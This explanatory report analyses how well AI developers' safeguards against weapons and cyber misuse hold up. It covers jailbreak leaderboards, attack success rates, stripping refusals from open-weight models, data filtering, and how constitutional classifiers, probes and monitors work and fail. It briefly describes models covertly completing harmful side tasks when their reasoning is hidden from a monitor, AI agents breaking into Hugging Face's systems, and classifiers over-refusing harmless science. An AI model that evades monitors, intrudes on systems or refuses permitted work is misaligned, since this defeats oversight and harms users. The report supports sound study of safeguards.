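*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports AISI's results in hours of expert work instead of dollars. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. AISI eventually broke every system it tested. Unlike tests that use a fixed list of attacks, this measure reflects the skill of an attacker who adapts, but the result also depends on the expert. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would now need weeks to break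 the best-protected models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A fixed list of attacks may also overstate the robustness of models whose developers search for jailbreaks in a similar way. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company that searches on that scale has probably already found and blocked most of the jailbreaks that 1,500 combinations of public techniques would reveal. This makes the model more secure, but it is little evidence of how well the model would resist new kinds of attack.

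### Single answers and useful answers

No attack tested on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol worked on 75% of the requests in a domain. FAR.AI's press release says the two models "did not fail once", but GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmful help with one cyber request even without a jailbreak, and the results would not show an attack that worked on 60% of the requests in every domain. The 75% threshold is reasonable for judging the risk from someone who needs help with many steps of a project, but it is too high for judging the risk from someone who needs one particular answer.

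The judge also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. In The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave cites one team that measured accuracy losses of up to 92% and a later study by Anthropic researchers that found almost none in newer models. He concludes that nobody should rely on the tax for safety. The researchers also compiled the checklists from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, so if DeepSeek was wrong about a procedure, an answer that repeated its mistakes could score higher than a correct one.

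These problems affect all four models, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds of successes and none. They matter more for the claim that $58 buys real help with a weapon, which the test doesn't establish.

### How the developers responded

FAR.AI sent its full findings to all four companies before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He has a point, because the researchers wrote technical requests that were clearly harmful but deliberately avoided concentrating on the worst cases, which safeguards may recognise more easily. Gemini may do better on those cases, but when the researchers tested two of its competitors with the same requests, they found no universal jailbreak for either.

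An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not respond to a reporter's request for comment. Gleave says that when FAR.AI privately reported serious universal jailbreaks, one developer replied that fixing the problem was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority.

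FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. The July results include three older models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, resisted every attack, as their successors did. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biological jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, also found a decline on its general security index, from 70.28 for Grok 4.3 to 45.20 for Grok 4.5. A developer's newest model is therefore not always its best protected, and the July figures can't replace tests of later models.

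Other groups have begun to test those later models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan that covers Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, among others. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, the kind of attack FAR.AI left out.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

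Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets practical help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, though FAR.AI stresses that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security.

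*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's standard partly addresses this by giving every developer the same test. But terms in the standard such as "reasonable" and "reliably" are open to interpretation, and only governments, developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted details. Buyers and regulators who want to write such a minimum standard into contracts or law would first need more precise definitions.

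FAR.AI claims that every weakness it found already has a defence in use at another company, and concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The test supports part of this. Two companies sold models that withstood all 1,500 attacks in all five domains, so a commercial product can be protected against these attacks. Google and xAI also protected their own models much better in biology than in chemistry, which suggests that they have the skills but had not applied them as fully to chemistry.

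The test doesn't show which defence stopped which attack, so another developer could not tell from the results which parts it needs to copy. FAR.AI credits several independent layers of protection, but the researchers tested each service from the outside and could not switch off individual layers. Their data on blocked requests suggest that the two strong models' defences work differently. Anthropic's API blocked every plain request in every domain before Claude Fable 5 began to answer, while OpenAI's did so for at most 3% of those on chemical weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every chemical attack, so something other than blocking requests at the start must have stopped them.

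The test also doesn't show how much the protection inconveniences ordinary users, because it contains no harmless requests. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service classified this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. A company that wanted to keep answering such questions normally might reasonably hesitate to copy Anthropic's settings, at least until someone tests the same models with both FAR.AI's attacks and a set of harmless requests.

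The word "choice" also understates how long these safeguards took to build. Anthropic introduced its layered defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of both companies' current safeguards to more than a year of testing and repair since then. Google and xAI can start from published methods, but they would still have to adapt them to their own models and find the remaining weaknesses.

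## Models whose safeguards can be removed

Google and xAI run the services through which customers use their strongest models, so they can add a filter at any time. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek sell access to their models but also publish the weights (the models' parameters). In most comparisons, open-weight models are among the weakest at refusing such requests. All of those in SecureBio's ranking refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts.

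Open weights only partly explain why models differ in refusing. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test of AI agents, found a lower attack success rate for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1 than for several closed models, and ranked it second to the Claude series. Two closed models, Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were in the worst group. The test covers agents' general risks, not CBRN weapons, but it suggests that a company can publish a model's weights and still train the model to refuse fairly well.

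### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it.

The biology result is hard to interpret without seeing the tasks, because dual-use work often has a legitimate purpose. Claude Opus 4.7 is also a very cautious comparison, since it refused about three-quarters of the harmless protein-design requests from Weidener and colleagues. The Next Web does not say whether SaferAI used Z.ai's API or ran its own copy of the model, so the result could apply to Z.ai's service or to the model alone.

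The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with other models on a private set of sensitive biology questions in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the American ones, and its answers were more detailed than theirs. CAISI measured how readily and how fully the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct. Its safeguard tests covered only biology and cyberattacks, not chemical, radiological or nuclear requests.

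Part of the gap between the American models and GLM-5.2 may come from how CAISI tested them. CAISI used the American models through their normal services, with the developers' filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights and added no filter. This is a fair comparison for an attacker who would run a private copy, but CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's API might have given different results.

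CAISI's cyber tests may explain why SaferAI saw no refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Its refusals seem to depend on whether the user states a malicious purpose, and SaferAI's tasks may not have stated one.

Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and CAISI rated the model moderately robust to them. But CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals instead of using a jailbreak.

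### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when FAR.AI tested it through DeepSeek's own API. The researchers then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time and required no expertise in machine learning. The quickest was a jailbreak already posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged.

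The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues give neither the number of prompts nor their criteria for a successful attack, so their results can't be compared exactly with FAR.AI's later leaderboard. Still, their 98% success rate is far above the leaderboard's 75% threshold, which no attack on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro reached in biology.

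The perfect score on direct requests may be due more to the requests than to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro only occasionally refused cyber tasks, and that a few repeat attempts got past those refusals. The US government's CAISI also evaluated the model, but measured only its capability and cost, which doesn't help settle the question.

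### What a developer can fix and what it can't

Struppek and colleagues found the unpatched jailbreak on DeepSeek's own API, which DeepSeek controls, although they present it as a danger of open-weight releases. Even after publishing the weights, DeepSeek could have put a classifier in front of the API, as Anthropic does, and blocked a jailbreak that was already public. DeepSeek's API is therefore weak for the same kind of reason as Grok's or Gemini's.

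Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't read their requests, block the answers, ban them or withdraw the copy. It can release a safer version, but the old one remains in circulation. Other companies that host the model can add their own filters. The Next Web describes one such filter, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral called Shieldstral. An attacker running a private copy can leave the classifier out.

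Refusal training stays in the weights, but it mainly changes what a model will say and leaves much of its knowledge in place. Further training on a small amount of text, or a direct edit to the model's internal workings, can remove the refusals. Most people would not need to make these changes themselves. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that thousands of altered copies with no refusals are already available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

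FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures how much danger the refusals were holding back. It multiplies a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it answers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of the requests, which gives it a score of 0.07. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score rises to about 0.67. For a weaker model with 40% accuracy, the same change would raise the score only from 0.04 to 0.38.

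In tests on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap between the two scores grew with model size. These are older models, and the measure is crude because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Still, when two open-weight models refuse equally often, the more capable one is likely to be more dangerous after someone alters it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

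Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. Before pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, they search the collection for documents they don't want. Simple rules, such as lists of terms, can flag suspicious documents with little computation, and a trained classifier can judge them more carefully. *Position* (2026) describes this combination as established practice for cleaning training data in general. The developers then train the model on the remaining documents. Because the safeguard is a gap in the model's knowledge, a person who downloads the model has no filter to switch off.

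An attacker can try to undo data filtering by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the removed material. Researchers therefore usually measure this safeguard by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that two earlier studies, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, found that undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

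Filtering has also become the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could tell how much ability the filtering had removed or how much of it the fine-tuning had restored. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* addresses this by comparing protein models of several sizes trained with different amounts of filtering.

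In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. They alternated ordinary training, which makes a model better at predicting its training text, with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then fine-tuned the model on PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. This took more than 20 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as it did after filtering alone.

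However, the model had only 1 billion parameters, while Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The trade-off between resistance and damage to other knowledge improved as Glarou and Jaggi tested larger models, but the 1-billion-parameter result may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger. Someone who wants to restore one narrow piece of knowledge might also need much less text than it takes to catch up with an unfiltered model on all of medicine.

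Even perfect filtering would not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user pastes into a prompt or that an agent finds online. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the harmless science it learned. And a developer can't apply filtering to an existing model, but must train a new one instead.

Filtering also removes knowledge for every user, virologists as well as attackers, so a developer that wants to offer verified scientists a fuller version must train a second model or use a different technique. *Position* raises the political objection that a government or company could use the same tools to remove facts it dislikes. If it altered a public dataset, it could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a reason to publish a broad description of what a filter removes, though a full list would point attackers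 to the dangerous documents.

### Whether the weakest model sets the level of protection

One argument is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards do little to protect the public while a capable open-weight model is available, because anyone who is refused can download that model instead. On this view, a closed model's safeguards matter only for help that the best open-weight model couldn't give.

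The amount depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Evaluators estimate this lag by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of an earlier closed model of similar ability.

| Test | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
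| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, its safeguards may therefore keep that ability from attackers for roughly four to eight months. AISI values this delay because it gives defenders time to prepare using the strongest closed models. It also warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other fields, and that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

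The delay may be less useful against CBRN weapons, because companies can patch software in a few months, while new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take longer. The lag in scientific knowledge may also be smaller than the table suggests. On a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9% and GPT-5.5 at 95.5%, each with a standard error of about two points. Closed models may still be well ahead in practical laboratory help, which these questions don't test.

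The lag of open-weight models also protects the public only from dangerous abilities that the leading models gained recently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, now performs about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons. Overall performance is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but open-weight models may already have reached the level at which the two companies decided that extra safeguards were necessary.

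Switching models takes effort, so a refusal may still stop someone impulsive or unskilled, but refusal tests don't measure how many people would give up. Price is unlikely to stop many. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Running such large models privately requires expensive hardware, but other companies rent out access to them. A careful attacker also has a reason to switch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that OpenAI can detect and ban someone who misuses ChatGPT, while nobody monitors a private copy of a model.

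Defenders of open release point out that hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change. Safety researchers can also study its internal workings. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can then fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. These benefits are a reason to allow open releases, but they aren't evidence against the claim that such releases weaken the protection closed models provide.

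*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and on how safe the developer has shown it to be. Z.ai took a small step in this direction with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and worked with vetted security partners in the meantime. The delay was a response to the model's hacking skills. For biological or chemical weapons, two weeks of testing would be useful mainly if Z.ai were prepared to keep the weights private after a bad result.

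## Which safeguards the developers use

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards that a downloaded copy would lack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an Anthropic model with different combinations of safeguards, using a sample of prompts from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack its defences. Without any safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, a classifier that checked the requests lowered it to 2%, and a second classifier that checked the answers lowered it to 0.5%.

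The starting rate is low because many attackers had reworded the questions until their meaning changed. These prompts often look harmless, which is probably also why refusal training made so little difference. The test is therefore a good measure of how much classifiers help against disguised requests, but it provides little evidence about plain ones.

### Refusal training

With refusal training, the same model decides whether to answer a request and writes the answer. It can base the decision on the whole conversation, and this adds almost no computation because no second model has to run. But developers must retrain the model to correct a mistake, and it may answer a harmful request that is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

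Refusal training can block many of the plainer requests, and Claude Opus 4 is the best example. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the model's classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. When Kumar and colleagues tested the model that spring, three-quarters of their own 200 prompts concerned chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the model had answered all of those, its attack success rate would have been at least 75%. The actual rate was 2% to 28%, depending on how the testers worded the requests. Unless Anthropic widened the classifiers within weeks of the release, most of the refusals on those prompts came from the model's own training. The best-known result in Anthropic's favour is therefore mainly evidence about refusal training, although the company is better known for its classifiers.

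Refusal training can also differ within one company. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 analysis from FAR.AI, reports that of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous chemistry requests it received and o1, which reasons before answering, with fewer than 15%. Both models scored 70–75% on a standard test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, so knowledge can't explain the difference. The gap may come from o1's reasoning or from other differences in how OpenAI trained the two models.

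### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a list of what users may and may not ask, written in ordinary language. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with producing restricted chemicals on a larger scale. The allowed subjects matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones would learn to block anything resembling them.

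A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of questions for both lists, with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or insert them into known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues added harmless conversations from contractors and trained two classifiers on all of this data, one to check requests and one to check answers. When Anthropic wants to cover a new danger, it can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting for real attacks.

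The answer classifier has a harder job, because the user is already reading the answer as the model writes it. At each token, it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the quantity to minimise is

loss = λ × error in predicting the next token + sum, over every position, of the error in predicting whether the whole answer is harmful

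The first term of the training loss, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. Since the service can't take back text that the user has seen, the training gradually replaced the estimate at each position with the highest estimate up to that point. This trains the classifier to flag text only on strong evidence.

Sharma and colleagues tested two quite different versions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the first, a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that got answers to all ten CBRN questions. Nine of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, but none contained answers to all ten. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not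 have sold it.

The second version was practical, but the evidence that it resists jailbreaks comes from automated attacks. When chemical-weapons requests were disguised in ways absent from the classifiers' training, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was larger on questions about chemistry. Another version, with the prototype's broader CBRN rules, refused about 1.74% of traffic. The study therefore doesn't show that one system had both the prototype's resistance to human attackers and the second version's low refusal rate.

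Accounts also differ on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues say nobody did, while Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bounty programme had found one. The later account may include another round of the programme. It may also count a report that Sharma and colleagues excluded because a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

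### What changed in 2026

The 2025 classifiers shared a weakness because one saw only the request and the other only the answer. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material or have the model reply in coded language that made no sense without the question. But two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Since the loss varied so much, a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

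Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that sees the question and the answer together. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so that the expensive one had to check only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a very simple calculation on the numbers that the language model produces internally as it writes:

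probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of internal numbers at the current token, W and b are weights learned from examples, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the language model has already computed ψ, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

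One suspicious word should not stop an answer, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. Its training also gives most weight to the tokens at which it is most confident of harm. Otherwise, it would learn to distrust a perfectly innocent opening merely because some examples with that opening turned harmful later. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the second classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two:

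final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 would give a combined score of 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and whether the system blocked the answer would depend on the threshold.

The researchers paid people to attack each design. They counted a weakness as high-risk if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answers.

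| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

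The safeguards clearly require less compute than before. The paper's 40-fold reduction compares the last design with the second; compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the last design adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This fits the earlier figure of 23.7%, which a 29-fold reduction would lower to about 0.8%.

The evidence for stronger protection is weaker, because the attackers found so few weaknesses in any design. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, the attackers would still have found at most one weakness in the last design about 15% of the time, given the numbers of attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last design in roughly 1,700 hours, but that alone is little reassurance. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the third design either, and outside experts then broke it with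 automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic's claim of 87% fewer refusals also depends on the baseline. It compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The reduction is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% that the table gives for the older design. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 exchanges, but most people don't use Claude for biology or chemistry. If one exchange in 200 concerned those subjects and all the refusals were among them, the refusal rate for those subjects would be 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. That finding fits protein designers' complaints better than the overall refusal rate does.

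Anthropic built a separate classifier for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test on hundreds of artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the true false alarm rate could be nearly 4%.

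Other developers know about these methods. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage arrangement for biology, but its first stage checks whether a message is about biology rather than whether it shows signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter should miss fewer disguised questions about biology, but it must also send every student's biology question to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same combination of a probe and a larger model, and cites evidence that it keeps most of the larger model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

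### Monitors, account enforcement and vetted access

Some developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This can reveal a purpose that isn't obvious from the request or the answer, but it requires another model to process a lot of extra text. It also fails if the reasoning is hidden or leaves out what matters. Anthropic (2026) gives figures for a related problem, in which a model secretly carries out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never did this undetected when a monitor could read its reasoning. On one test with the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Those tests did not involve users asking for weapons, so they show only how much a monitor can depend on visible reasoning.

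Account enforcement starts after the user has received the answer. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over stored conversations, as its privacy and retention rules allow. It also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and has firms monitor forums and black markets for them. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it uses a language model to generate many variations and trains the live classifier on them within days or weeks. This works best against attacks similar to the original.

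Anthropic (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse in seven areas, including biology, and shared intelligence with authorities. The cases show that Anthropic does act against misuse, but not how many people it missed. Someone who needs only one answer may also not care about losing an account afterwards.

Vetted access removes restrictions for people with a legitimate need. Anthropic checks that an organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, and can then exempt it from particular classifiers. It continues to monitor these customers and can switch the classifiers back on. The checks take staff time, and the safeguard fails if they miss someone, as they would with a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory.

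Anthropic now sells one model under two names, and the difference in what the two will answer is entirely due to policy. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for work in security and the life sciences and is available only through restricted programmes.

Exemptions can also go wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Refusal tests through the public API would not have revealed this.

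Testers can also misidentify the model they are testing. When a classifier stops a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 5, so a tester who judges only the text may attribute Opus 5's answer to Fable 5.

### When a developer switches the stronger protection on

Classifiers cost money and annoy customers, so developers do not put them on every model. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protection for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. The requirement also applied to any model that the company had not yet established was safely below that level of capability.

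Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold for stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did better on tests related to acquiring viruses, and experts who probed it found its behaviour more worrying. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the classifiers as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and was released with only the baseline protection, which included refusal training.

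This decision probably explains much of the gap of more than 60 points between the two models on BioTIER. But Anthropic had also judged that Sonnet 4's answers would be less useful to an attacker, so the models differ less in danger than their refusal rates suggest.

Anthropic now treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, according to its model reports of October 2026. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same filters as Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have broader filters that also restrict dual-use biological research. Sonnet 5.5 may therefore answer a scientist's question that the more capable Opus 5.5 would not.

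Formal thresholds explain only part of this. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 has not reached its higher threshold, which is for models that could help develop new kinds of weapons, but it applied the broader filters anyway. Both thresholds now concern chemical and biological weapons, while the 2025 threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

A threshold has little effect unless the company has to act when it is crossed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, reports that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. It also reports that the frameworks of all the leading American companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

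### What eight developers have in place

The table combines the companies' own documents with results from outside testers, as of early October 2026. A safeguard marked "Not established" may still exist, because outsiders can usually detect a filter only when it blocks something and the API reports the block.

| Developer | Safeguards for CBRN | Start | Models and access paths | Published evidence |
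|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusal training, classifiers, stored-conversation checks, account enforcement, vetted access | Classifiers in May 2025, at first for biology only | Current Claude models, including through cloud resellers; looser for vetted users of Mythos 5.1 | Two technical papers, safeguard and model reports, outside tests |
| OpenAI | Two-stage biology filter, account bans | July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent | Filter confirmed in the API for GPT-5.5; resellers not established | System cards, outside tests |
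| Google | Biology filter; little blocking of plain chemical requests | Stronger safeguards in 2025; filter visible by July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API; other paths not established | Outside tests, research on probes |
| xAI | Filter for biology and, less consistently, chemistry | 2025, by xAI's account | Grok 4.5 through the API; other paths not established | xAI's own refusal figures, outside tests |
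| Meta | Safety framework, bounty covering catastrophic risks; filters not established | Not established | Not established | Framework, outside tests of general refusals |
| Mistral | Optional open-weight classifier; use on its own service not established | Not established | Not established | Outside tests |
| Cohere | Not established | Not established | Not established | One model in Enkrypt AI's July 2025 results |
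| Amazon | Not established for its own models | Not established | Also resells Claude, with Anthropic's classifiers | Not established |

Anthropic's row is the longest partly because Anthropic publishes the most. The company acknowledges that others have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5. The Amazon row also shows that the name of the company selling access to a model is not enough to identify its safeguards. Anthropic says its live classifiers work the same way on other companies' platforms, but the technical details of its checks on stored conversations differ somewhat.

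Developers' own refusal figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. In 2025, xAI reported that even without filters, its models answered none of the harmful requests in its test when asked plainly and 1% when it used a jailbreak. Later Grok models did much worse on BioTIER and in FAR.AI's tests. The models and prompts were different, so xAI's figures may have been accurate for its own test. But a developer that tests blatant requests and a few well-known jailbreaks can easily report a compliance rate close to zero.

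### Which comparisons isolate a safeguard

The best evidence that classifiers cause refusals comes from tests in which only the classifiers changed. Anthropic ran two such tests, one layer by layer and one on chemical-weapons requests, but both used the company's own prompts and grading on models that are now old. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise on BioTIER is nearly as strong evidence, because outsiders measured it and could trace it to a filter.

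Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 isolates the effect of the classifiers less well, because Opus 4 is more capable and may have had different refusal training. Its low attack success rate outside biology suggests that its refusal training was strong, so some of the 60-point gap on BioTIER could have remained without the classifiers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would make a better comparison because they are the same model. Someone with access to both could send them identical prompts and attribute any difference in their responses to the safeguards.

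FAR.AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were both better protected in biology than in chemistry. Comparing the two fields within one model keeps the company and model size the same, but the requests differ, so this is weaker evidence of a filter's effect than a test on identical requests.

Comparisons between companies are much weaker evidence about any particular safeguard. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first and Mistral last, which matches their positions in most refusal tests. But it gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh, far below OpenAI and Google, even though xAI's Grok 4.20 had refused more of BioTIER's high-risk requests in May than any model from either company. The grades are based on 37 indicators, from whistleblowing to military contracts, so a company can score badly overall and still have an effective filter for biology requests.

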